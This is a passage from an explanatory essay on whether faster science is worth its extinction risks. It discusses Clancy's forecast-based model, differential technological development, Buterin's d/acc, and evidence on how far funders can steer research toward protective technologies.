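Extinction would also destroy everything that might come after the present kind of world. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of current welfare, each equal to a year of life for everyone now alive. In the realistic model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of these years, or 11 days of life for the whole world, with the superforecasters' risk, and about 0.021, or 8 days, with the experts'.

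Bringing the dangerous period forward by a year costs the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future. The two sides balance when the future is worth

- 0.03 × 625,000, or about 19,000 years of current welfare, on the superforecasters' figures;
- 0.021 × 4,375, or about 95 years, on the experts' figures.

If the future is worth more than this, pausing science is the better choice in the model. With the simple health model, the thresholds are about 91,000 and 470 years.

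Clancy cites Tyler Cowen, an economist who defends growth but once said that around ten billion people would live on Earth for centuries, not for 50,000 years. On that view, science would be too dangerous if the experts were right but probably acceptable if the superforecasters were. Greater wealth would lower the number of years needed only modestly, because on Clancy's scale a year in a world ten times as rich is worth slightly more than twice as much as a year today.

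For a longtermist, even the superforecasters' risk is too high in this version of the model. If humanity could otherwise expect a million years at today's level of welfare, a risk of one in 625,000 would mean an expected loss of 1.6 of those years, about 50 times what a year of science contributes. But Clancy has so far assumed that science brings the danger forward without reducing it, so Ord's conclusion about science and risk is built into this version of the model rather than derived from it.

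Clancy relaxes the assumption by supposing that a year of better science also permanently lowers the yearly risk of extinction. With a 2% chance each year that the present kind of world ends, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average. One more year makes it 2% longer, so the yearly risk has to fall by about 2% to compensate. Clancy estimates that a year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%. If it reduced the danger from engineered viruses by no more than that, it would still raise the total risk of extinction.

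However, this result depends heavily on how long the danger would otherwise last. Clancy chose 2% partly because it strengthens the case for pausing, and he also derives a rate of 0.2% from the tournament's forecasts. At 0.2%, the dangerous period would last about 500 years on average, and reducing the risk by roughly 0.2% would be enough to offset the danger starting sooner. A year of science that lowered the risk by 0.26% would then make extinction less likely, which is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

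### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted these answers best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. This suggests that the better predictors understood the opposing arguments better, but it does not show that they were better at predicting pandemics.

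He also suspects that the experts are generally pessimistic. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the third least worried. Views about AI shouldn't affect estimates of natural disasters, so he thinks temperament explains some of the gap. People who worry about catastrophes may be more likely to become experts on them.

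The experts' track record provides a little more evidence. In an earlier project, specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, with a midpoint of about 2.8. Apparently one attack occurred, which fits the lower estimates best but is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

Even if the experts are right, Clancy puts the chance that it is too late for a pause to help at 50%, because the crucial discoveries may already have been made, with only better AI or other tools still needed. Science would then have benefits and no effect on when the danger began. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing countermeasures sooner. After May 2020, for instance, about 5% of new academic papers were about COVID-19, which shows how quickly researchers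 can turn to a new threat. Multiplying 25% by 50% and 50% gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance could still decide the matter, but he declines to calculate an overall answer because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. A rough calculation is still possible. If there is a 6% chance that a year of science adds the experts' one in 4,375 risk of extinction, the expected loss exceeds 0.03 years of current welfare once the future is worth more than about 2,100 such years. This leaves out any reduction in extinction risk in the more hopeful cases, which could easily reverse the result. So a longtermist using Clancy's odds has good reason to remain unsure whether science is good, even though Clancy can be over 90% confident that it is.

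Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate aims, because he thinks they are weakly linked in most cases and that the risks are serious enough to deserve dedicated work.

### Criticism of the model

Readers of Clancy's online summary mainly objected to his treatment of the distant future. One argued that, at a discount rate of 1% a year, people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of today's civilisation for a slightly better meal. Another replied that those people couldn't have known how to protect or destroy a distant civilisation, so they were right to ignore such choices.

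The objection is only partly fair to Clancy. His 2% rate applies to the present kind of world, and he lets readers choose the value of whatever follows. But he uses discount rates to suggest which values are reasonable. Valuing the future at 19,000 years of current welfare requires a rate of about 0.05% a year if incomes keep growing by 1%, and he considers that rate extremely low. Valuing it at 95 years requires a less extreme 1.4%. The critic suggested a rate that falls over time, perhaps from 1% in the next few years to 0.01% after several centuries, since people aren't much more ignorant about the year 1,000,010 than about the year 1,000,000. The critic also thought settling space could make the population 100 to 10,000 times larger, so that a fairly short future would pass even the higher threshold. A third reader pointed out that this counts a larger population as proportionally more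 valuable, which many philosophers reject.

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, also reviewed the report. According to *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025), the report scored 4.5 out of 5 for the standard of journal it deserved but 2.0 for the standard of journal likely to publish it. This was the widest gap among 45 papers, although the score came from a single evaluator.

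### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the forecasts that had resolved by mid-2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), it reported no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These results weaken Clancy's case for siding with the superforecasters, especially where AI affects the danger from biology, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

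The same institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about AI assistance in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that it already had. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would bring the risk down to about 0.4%.

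Multiplying Clancy's inputs by five gives a rough idea of what this might mean. The experts' estimate of extra mortality would rise from 0.0385% to about 0.19% a year, above his break-even risk, so science would look harmful even if the distant future were given no weight. The superforecasters' estimate would rise to only about 0.01%, and science would still look very good as long as civilisation survived. If their estimate of extinction risk were also five times higher, their threshold for the value of the future would fall from 19,000 years to about 3,500.

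There are good reasons not to multiply all the risk estimates by five, however. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is hundreds of times smaller than one that kills 1% of humanity, so a fivefold rise in the risk of the smaller epidemic needn't mean the same rise for the larger one. The tournament's participants may also have already allowed for some help from AI. More importantly, if AI companies are creating the extra danger, pausing academic science may not delay it. That would be Clancy's case in which the pause comes too late, and science would remain worthwhile at any level of risk short of certain death.

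Newer research might also narrow the gap between superforecasters and experts. In an online discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a forecasting researcher wrote that the two groups had so far been relatively aligned on biological risks involving AI. Even if they agree about epidemics, they may not agree about extinction, where the original forecasts differed most.

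Faster progress in AI would also change Clancy's discounting. If the yearly chance of a transformed world were 5% instead of 2%, the chance that the present kind of world lasts until the benefits of today's science arrive would fall from 22% to about 2%. The chance that it lasts the 15 years until the dangerous period would fall much less proportionally, from 74% to 46%. Delay would therefore look better, unless the transformation brought new dangers.

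### How much risk growth is worth

Clancy takes the value of extra income as given, but the economist Charles Jones shows how much can depend on it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time, and if they do, they keep their new standard of living and face no further risk.

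Another year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything. Since 10% divided by 1% is ten, the risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the current value in the United States at about six times, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop using AI when it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

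How soon this happens depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If γ is 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central value, the same formula gives about eight years of use and an 8% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should never start, whatever the value of γ, because growth would justify the risk only if a year of life were worth less than five years' consumption.

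When γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth has limited value. If γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year from 6 units to 7. A person who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living should therefore refuse any single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

Clancy's logarithm corresponds to a γ of 1, the value most favourable to growth in Jones's table, but his result for a world in which civilisation survives doesn't depend on that choice. If extra income were worth nothing to the grandchild in the simplified calculation, the gain from longer life alone would still give a break-even risk of about 0.13%, more than three times the extra mortality implied by the tournament experts' forecasts.

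Longer lives also change Jones's answer, because years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. He considers AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For someone who discounts the future by 1% a year, a life with the higher death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, and one with the lower rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. That person would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for the longer life, even with no gain in consumption. But this calculation, like Bostrom's about superintelligence, leaves out future generations, and counting them would greatly lower the acceptable risk.

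Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares futures ranging from great abundance to extinction caused by AI. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases people should prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Their other paper that year, *The Paradox of Doom*, explains that people might still spend too little because a higher chance of extinction gives them less reason to invest in the future.

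Thorstad's point about lasting risk also applies to Clancy's thresholds. If Ord's one-in-six risk never fell, humanity could expect about five more centuries. At today's level of welfare, those centuries would be worth far less than the 19,000 years above which science does more harm than good on the superforecasters' figures, but more than the 95-year threshold on the experts' figures. A high risk from other sources can therefore make faster science look more acceptable.

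## Advancing protective technologies before dangerous ones

Clancy asked whether a year of science as a whole is worth its dangers, but a funder could pay for research that protects people and leave the dangerous research for later. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

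Bostrom thought bans probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if making it took no rare materials or big factories. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for a ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned product were a microscopic machine that copied itself in the wild. He argued that people have more control over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

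He considered research neutral for security if it advanced attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country did it and gained a lead over potential enemies. Neutral research might still help against natural hazards or have benefits unrelated to security. Ord's 2017 guess was close to the view that science as a whole is neutral in this sense.

### Why the order matters

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its countermeasure in year 15, and that each year in between carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe. The table shows what happens if the dates change.

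| Change | Danger arrives | Countermeasure arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 5 | about 5% |
| Both a year earlier | 9 | 14 | 5 | about 5% |
| All research a fifth faster | 8.3 | 12.5 | 4.2 | about 4% |
| Countermeasure three years earlier | 10 | 12 | 2 | about 2% |
| Danger three years earlier | 7 | 15 | 8 | about 8% |
| Danger three years later | 13 | 15 | 2 | about 2% |

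Making all research a fifth faster would be an enormous achievement, but it would lower the risk by less than a percentage point. Lowering the risk to 2% this way would require all research to go two and a half times as fast. Bringing the countermeasure forward by three years would also lower the risk to 2%, and might require extra work in only one field.

Moving both dates a year earlier doesn't change the risk because the danger hasn't started. If humanity were already in year 12, the same advancement would skip a year of danger. The benefit in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation comes from skipping danger in this way.

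The dates are hard to predict, but a funder doesn't need to know them. If a grant brings the danger forward by *a* days and the countermeasure forward by *b* days, humanity is exposed for *a* − *b* more days. In his argument about science, Ord assumes that *a* and *b* are roughly equal for general research. For research on the countermeasure alone, *a* should be close to zero, unless the work also teaches people how to do harm.

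Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that history could have gone better if technologies had arrived in a different order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that having them first would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. If people had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, they might have had settlements beyond the Earth before they could fight a nuclear war. Many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and people sometimes know how to make one long before anyone does, so the order depends a good deal on chance.

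The order in which technologies arrive matters even if bans can only delay them. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, as long as research doesn't stop. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* adds to Bostrom's urn of inventions the more hopeful assumption that people would be safe if they discovered every possible technology at once, including better ways to cooperate. Only certain orders of discovery would then be dangerous. This assumption is too optimistic if the urn contains a weapon that nothing can defend against, because then no order is safe for long.

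A countermeasure can't always come first, either. Nobody could design a lock for a nuclear weapon without knowing roughly how the weapon would work. Sandberg's clearest example of good timing is encryption. Powerful quantum computers will be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to replace it before such computers exist. They can do this because the new encryption runs on ordinary computers.

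### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted Bostrom's idea for governments, companies and charitable funders. They divide protective technologies into three classes, which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, illustrates in his own chapter:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that required a code.
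- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the technology that causes it. Seat belts and airbags do this for cars, and a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would do it for engineered pandemics.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk. Solar power can replace fossil fuels. Researchers have also proposed vaccines that would spread among wild animals by themselves, carried by a virus. A vaccine that needed no virus to carry it could protect the animals with less danger.

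The locks on nuclear weapons also show what can go wrong when safety measures are added late. Many officers resented the locks, and the military may have kept the codes set to all zeros for years. Sandberg concludes, as engineers do, that security should be part of the original design, because people often make later additions useless.

The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that the approach may help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Its main precedent, low-emission energy, arrived long after coal and oil. In the example above, bringing a countermeasure forward from year 15 to year 14 removes a year of danger, even if the dangerous technology has been in use since year 10.

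The paper first presented differential technology development as a principle of responsible innovation. The December 2023 version makes the more modest claim that it is one way to generate options, which governments should then weigh against their other aims. A vaccine programme that lowers the risk of extinction could still be unfair or too expensive, and knowing when technologies will arrive wouldn't reveal that.

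### Disagreement about what is defensive

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that people can always tell which technologies the principle favours. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he goes through Bostrom's original passage line by line and finds two surprising recommendations. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and would speed up defences against self-copying machines. He also wanted better surveillance, which would make it easier to enforce rules.

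Nielsen answers that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. In terms of the example, it might bring the countermeasure forward by three years and the danger forward by five. He suspects that few people today would call building superintelligence a protective measure. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default, since governments can use it to oppress people. But he also finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to defend itself, so he doesn't simply reverse Bostrom's list.

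His most troubling example is Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a seemingly defensive shield against nuclear missiles. Many analysts argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that its rival might act rashly before the shield was ready. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has enough only for their own side, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance. He reports that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether a given technology is protective or dangerous, but disagree about which it is.

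The principle is still useful. Nielsen has no trouble classifying flame-retardant building materials or better aircraft safety, and clean indoor air has no obvious use in an attack. Classification is hardest for new technologies with many uses, and for weapons, where safety depends on how a rival responds. Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly reassess each line of work, because a classification that was correct when funding started may later become wrong.

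He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be useful even if some people evade it. In the example, an imperfect ban that delays the dangerous technology by three years helps exactly as much as developing the countermeasure three years sooner.

### From technology to wisdom

Bostrom's definition covers technology, but Ord attributes the danger to power outgrowing wisdom, which suggests that people should also bring forward other kinds of progress. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", which means putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. Writing about artificial intelligence (AI), they wanted researchers to solve the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety faster than the problems of making AI more capable.

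The writer Brian Tomasik applied the idea to whole areas of study in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). Tomasik mainly wants to prevent suffering and would replace Muehlhauser and Salamon's "risk" with "suffering". He roughly ranks the fields by their likely effects. Faster technology may do more harm than good overall, with many exceptions, while social science is probably beneficial. The humanities and pure natural sciences fall in between. In an example about advising a cousin on university, he says these considerations slightly favour physics with philosophy over electrical engineering.

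Nuclear fission does not fit that advice well. Hahn was doing pure science in 1938, and electrical engineers had no part in the discovery that made the bomb possible. Tomasik's ranking may be right on average, but the largest danger science has produced so far came from a field he ranks near the safer end.

Tomasik's argument for patience is more persuasive. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they came close to building an artificial intelligence as capable as a person. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but probably not by as much as ours did over several more centuries. The relevant comparison is therefore how much wisdom people gain for each step in technology. Advocates of growth would have to show that countries would be more peaceful at a given level of technology if they had reached it faster, not just that richer countries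 are more peaceful and democratic.

He sees exceptions here too. Slow growth could lead to wars, and wars speed up military research. Caution can also backfire if only some people adopt it. If everybody except the fastest developers slowed down to think, the careful people would have less chance of influencing the outcome.

Ord uses the still broader term "differential progress", which includes moral and institutional progress, and he treats Bostrom's idea as a special case. Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, considered using Ord's term but chose the narrower one because it suited the existing research on responsible innovation. The difference in scope depends partly on what counts as technology, and they saw merit in including methods and the design of institutions. Under that definition, a better way to verify a treaty is a protective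 technology, and the two ideas are nearly the same.

### Ord's uncomfortable corollary

Ord's corollary is that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the rest is even worse. In the earlier example of an endogenous end, bringing all progress forward by a year loses 1 unit of value. Suppose that bringing only moral and institutional progress forward by a year would gain 3 units. If the effects add up, bringing everything else forward by a year must lose 4. Ord's candidates for "everything else" are technological, economic and scientific progress, because without them nobody could have built nuclear weapons, changed the climate or used up resources on a large scale. If advancing these by a year loses 4 units, delaying them by a year might gain about as much, which is why Ord tentatively argues for delay.

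The effects may not be additive, since one kind of progress can change the value of another. But the most natural interaction strengthens the corollary. If good institutions make new technology safer, advancing both together is worth more than the sum of advancing each alone. If doing both adds a bonus of 1 unit, advancing science and technology alone would have to be worth −5 units for the total to be −1.

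The corollary doesn't hold if humanity's end is exogenous, because advancing everything then gains 9 units in the same example. Morals and institutions account for 3 of those units, so advancing the rest would still gain 6, and there would be no reason to delay it.

Even if the total is negative, the corollary is about the remainder as a whole, which includes vaccines as well as weapons. If someone also separated out protective technologies and found that advancing them was worth 2 units, they would have to conclude that advancing the rest would lose 6 units instead of 4. The argument therefore supports identifying the harmful parts of science more than it supports delaying science in general. Choosing not to give those parts extra money is also a much milder step than trying to stop them.

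### Building defences instead of slowing down

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees with putting defence first but is much less willing to hold other research back. He set out his position in "My techno-optimism", an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He calls it "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025).

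Buterin objects to a general slowdown because technology and growth have done people enormous good, and any delay would deprive them of further benefits. He also thinks a slowdown would be unstable, because whoever cheats most would get ahead. He concedes that restraint works to some extent, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

Buterin also distrusts protection that depends on a powerful central authority. Bostrom, by contrast, recommended surveillance and thought a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refused to control a sufficiently dangerous technology. Buterin replies that the authority may itself be the source of the danger. He points out that government-funded research may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads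 through the air. So he favours tools that people can use without having to trust whoever is in charge.

He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from free instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to end an outbreak that, twenty years earlier, might have been five times as bad as COVID-19. No one has had to stop any research or order anyone to stay indoors.

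Sandberg offers another reason to concentrate on building protective technologies. If many groups are able to release something dangerous, one group that misjudges the risk is enough to cause harm, so prevention requires all of them to hold back. But a protective technology can be funded by a single funder who sees its value, even if all the others are mistaken. Scientists also resist cuts to their field far more than they resist new money for a different one. However, a single funder can also be wrong about what is protective, as Nielsen's examples show.

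The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan might succeed if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it could be only a few years away, so people would have to slow the dangerous work as well. The example of arrival dates supports their argument. If the danger came in year 3 instead of year 10, humanity would be exposed for 12 years, with a total risk of about 11%. Bringing the countermeasure forward by three years would still leave a risk of about 9%.

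In response, Buterin considered two ways to restrain AI. He would first make people legally liable for the harm AI causes, including the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, which would encourage everybody to improve their security. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army.

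This brings Buterin closer to Bostrom's original principle, which included slowing dangerous technologies. He regards both measures as temporary, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. A two-year pause would lower the risk in the last example from about 9% to 7% if work on the countermeasure continued. Unlike Ord, Buterin sees delay as a way to gain time in an emergency, and he doesn't suggest slowing science or economic growth in general.

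### Paying for protection

Protective research often has no obvious way to make money. Clean air in a public building benefits everyone who enters it, and a vaccine recipe that anybody may copy gives its inventor little to sell.

Some funding now follows the principle explicitly. Buterin supports open research on infectious disease through a fund called Balvi, and in January 2025 he reported progress on open-source vaccines and cheap medical imaging. Some of Balvi's grantees have built successful businesses while giving their designs away, but he expects other important projects to need continuing support. Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting companies, set up def/acc, a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. Safe Genes, an older programme from the US military's research agency, DARPA, had similar aims. It funded ways of controlling and reversing gene editing,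 and of cleaning up after modified organisms that escape.

Buterin is also trying to improve how funders choose between projects. He mentions an experiment in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 birds or 200,000. Because people are so bad at judging overall value, jurors in his "deep funding" scheme make a narrower judgment about which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and by how much. Jurors make a small random sample of these comparisons, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. This could direct money to obscure work that many other projects depend on.

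For reducing existential risk, though, the jurors' question is useful only if someone has already chosen the right result. If a project did a lot to speed up genetic engineering, the scheme would reward it accordingly, whether that engineering mostly helped people make vaccines or viruses.

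## Whether research can be steered in practice

A funder who has chosen protective research to support still has to find scientists to do it. Most scientists have spent years on other topics, and getting them to switch is expensive.

### The price of a new direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of research. Scientists normally send the NIH their own ideas, but it also sets money aside for topics it wants more work on, often ones where it has few active grants, and invites proposals. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for example, it invited proposals for vaccines and other measures against a list of dangerous pathogens, including Zika.

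Myers used a text-matching algorithm to compare these calls with the past publications of about 140,000 scientists, and checked who applied. This gave him some 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of answering a given call. More money raised the chance a little, but a topic close to the scientist's earlier work raised it far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

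The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to move a scientist one standard deviation further from past work. The figure in an earlier abstract of the study, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), is an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a very short distance. Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and lists three possible next projects, all still in virology and spaced about one standard deviation apart: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses. Ord thinks the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, which at that rate would have moved about 100 scientists by one standard deviation each.

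The money isn't necessarily wasted. In the 2018 abstract, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research about equal. By 2020 he thought the scientists who answered targeted calls might be productive enough to more than repay the extra cost. But he was measuring scientific output, and a funder who wants to reduce risk also cares about the subject of the research.

Scientists have good reason not to change topic or field. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions* (2026) studies American scientists who had trouble getting funding after working with Chinese colleagues. Many changed topics, and those who did had slightly more total funding than those who didn't, but changing topics was associated with fewer citations. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that even PhD applicants face a penalty for changing field. A recommendation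 from somebody who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, but those who changed field and enrolled were less likely to graduate.

The penalty may be smaller when a whole field is changing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that machine-learning researchers who stuck rigidly to their old topics during the rise of deep learning kept publishing but tended to produce less influential work. Scientists also moved quickly into COVID-19 research, but protection against extinction has to be in place before an emergency. At that stage, a funder will probably do best by paying people whose work is already close to what is needed. Somebody who makes vaccines for one virus can try to make them for a whole family of viruses. Retraining people who study how viruses spread to design air filters would cost much more.

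### Changing what companies invent

Governments can also steer companies' research by changing what is profitable. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its goods from "dirty" and "clean" inputs, such as coal and solar power. Researchers can improve either kind. If the dirty technology is already ahead, it has the larger market, so researchers keep improving it and the clean one falls further behind. A carbon tax and a research subsidy can reverse this. Once clean technology has caught up, researchers choose it for the profit, and the government can withdraw its support. Delay widens the gap, so the eventual transition brings a longer period of slow growth.

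If the two inputs are good enough substitutes, the policy needs to be only temporary. Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone might then be enough to avoid an environmental disaster, because poorer countries would adopt the better technology.

Evidence from patents supports the basic mechanism. In 2016 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues published a study of car industry patents in 80 countries over several decades. They compared companies that faced different fuel prices because they sold cars in different countries. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies that had produced dirty inventions in the past also tended to keep producing them, as the model predicts. The same year, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies inside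 the European Union's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They estimated that the market had raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10% among the companies it regulated, without reducing their other patenting. But those companies produced so few of Europe's low-carbon patents that the total rose by only about 1%.

The model fits solar power because a customer who buys it no longer needs coal. Most protection against extinction doesn't replace the dangerous technology in this way. A government that wants a biological weapon won't accept a vaccine or an air filter instead. Of the three classes that Sandbrink and colleagues describe, only substitute technologies fit the model well. Defensive technologies don't take customers from a rival as they improve, and many earn little for their inventors, so support for them would probably have to be permanent.

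### Where the results end up

Even if scientists study what funders pay for, their discoveries may be useful in other areas. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced NIH grants to the papers they funded and then to patents that cited those papers, up to 2012. It sorted the grants into 14,085 groups by disease area, scientific approach and year.

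The NIH might give more money to research areas that were about to succeed anyway, so comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used differences in funding that were close to luck. Each NIH institute ranks its applications and funds them in order until its budget runs out, and whether an application lands just above or just below the cut-off is mostly chance. A research area with ten applications near the cut-off could expect to win about five grants, so if it won seven, it had received a windfall of about two.

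By this method, an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. When the patents are split by disease, the same money produced 1.4 in the disease area it was meant for and 2.2 in other areas. (These are separate estimates, so they don't add up to 2.7.) The margins of error are wide, and a method that uses all the variation in funding gives 2.7 in the intended area and 2.3 in others. Either way, roughly half of the benefit went to diseases that the funder wasn't aiming at. One would expect this from basic research. The National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that helps somebody working on tissue regeneration.

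Such spillovers are a bonus for most purposes, but they are a problem for anyone trying to advance protection without advancing danger, because some of the money may speed up dangerous work. How much this matters depends on where the results go. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grant would bring a countermeasure forward by ten days if all of its results stayed on target. If half of them spread evenly between protective and dangerous work, the countermeasure arrives seven and a half days sooner and the danger two and a half days sooner. People are then exposed for five fewer days instead of ten, which is half the benefit, but the grant is still worth making. It would do harm only if the stray results went mostly to dangerous work and brought the danger forward by more than the grant brought the countermeasure forward.

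Azoulay and colleagues didn't measure how often results outside the intended field are dangerous. A patent for a heart drug that grew out of cancer research is harmless, and their figures would be the same whether one such unexpected result in ten was dangerous or one in ten million. The study is strong evidence that basic research is hard to direct, but much weaker evidence about applied work, such as testing an air filter or stockpiling masks, which has fewer unexpected uses.

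### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives examples of technologies that were easier and harder to redirect. The chemist Thomas Midgley introduced leaded petrol, which turned out to poison people, and the refrigerant freon, which turned out to damage the ozone layer. Governments eventually forced a switch to safer alternatives, and their rules also encouraged research to improve those alternatives. Nuclear reactors were harder to change. Heavy-water reactors were cheaper to run at first and probably safer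 than ordinary-water reactors. But ordinary-water reactors were used in nuclear submarines, companies built on that experience, and the other designs fell behind.

Gans models a choice between two new technologies, each of which may prove harmful, where people can find out only by using them. Each starts with a chance μ of being harmful. If half the economy uses one for a while and no harm appears, that chance falls to μ/(2 − μ), for example from 40% to 25%. If the whole economy uses the first technology without harm, its risk falls to zero, but the second stays at 40% because nobody has learned anything about it.

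His results don't favour early steering. Putting scientists on the neglected technology provides an alternative if the leading one proves harmful, but it can be better to put even more scientists on the leading one, so that its benefits outweigh the harm. He also finds that making people pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting research beforehand.

Neither result carries over well to extinction. The worst harm in Gans's main model is at most twice as large as the benefit of a single step of improvement, so society can always bear the harm and learn from it. Humanity can't learn from its own extinction, and no court would be left to award damages. Legal liability, which Buterin also favours, can still discourage smaller accidents and might make laboratories more careful in general. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma doesn't apply to the largest dangers, so people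 have to rely on what they can foresee.

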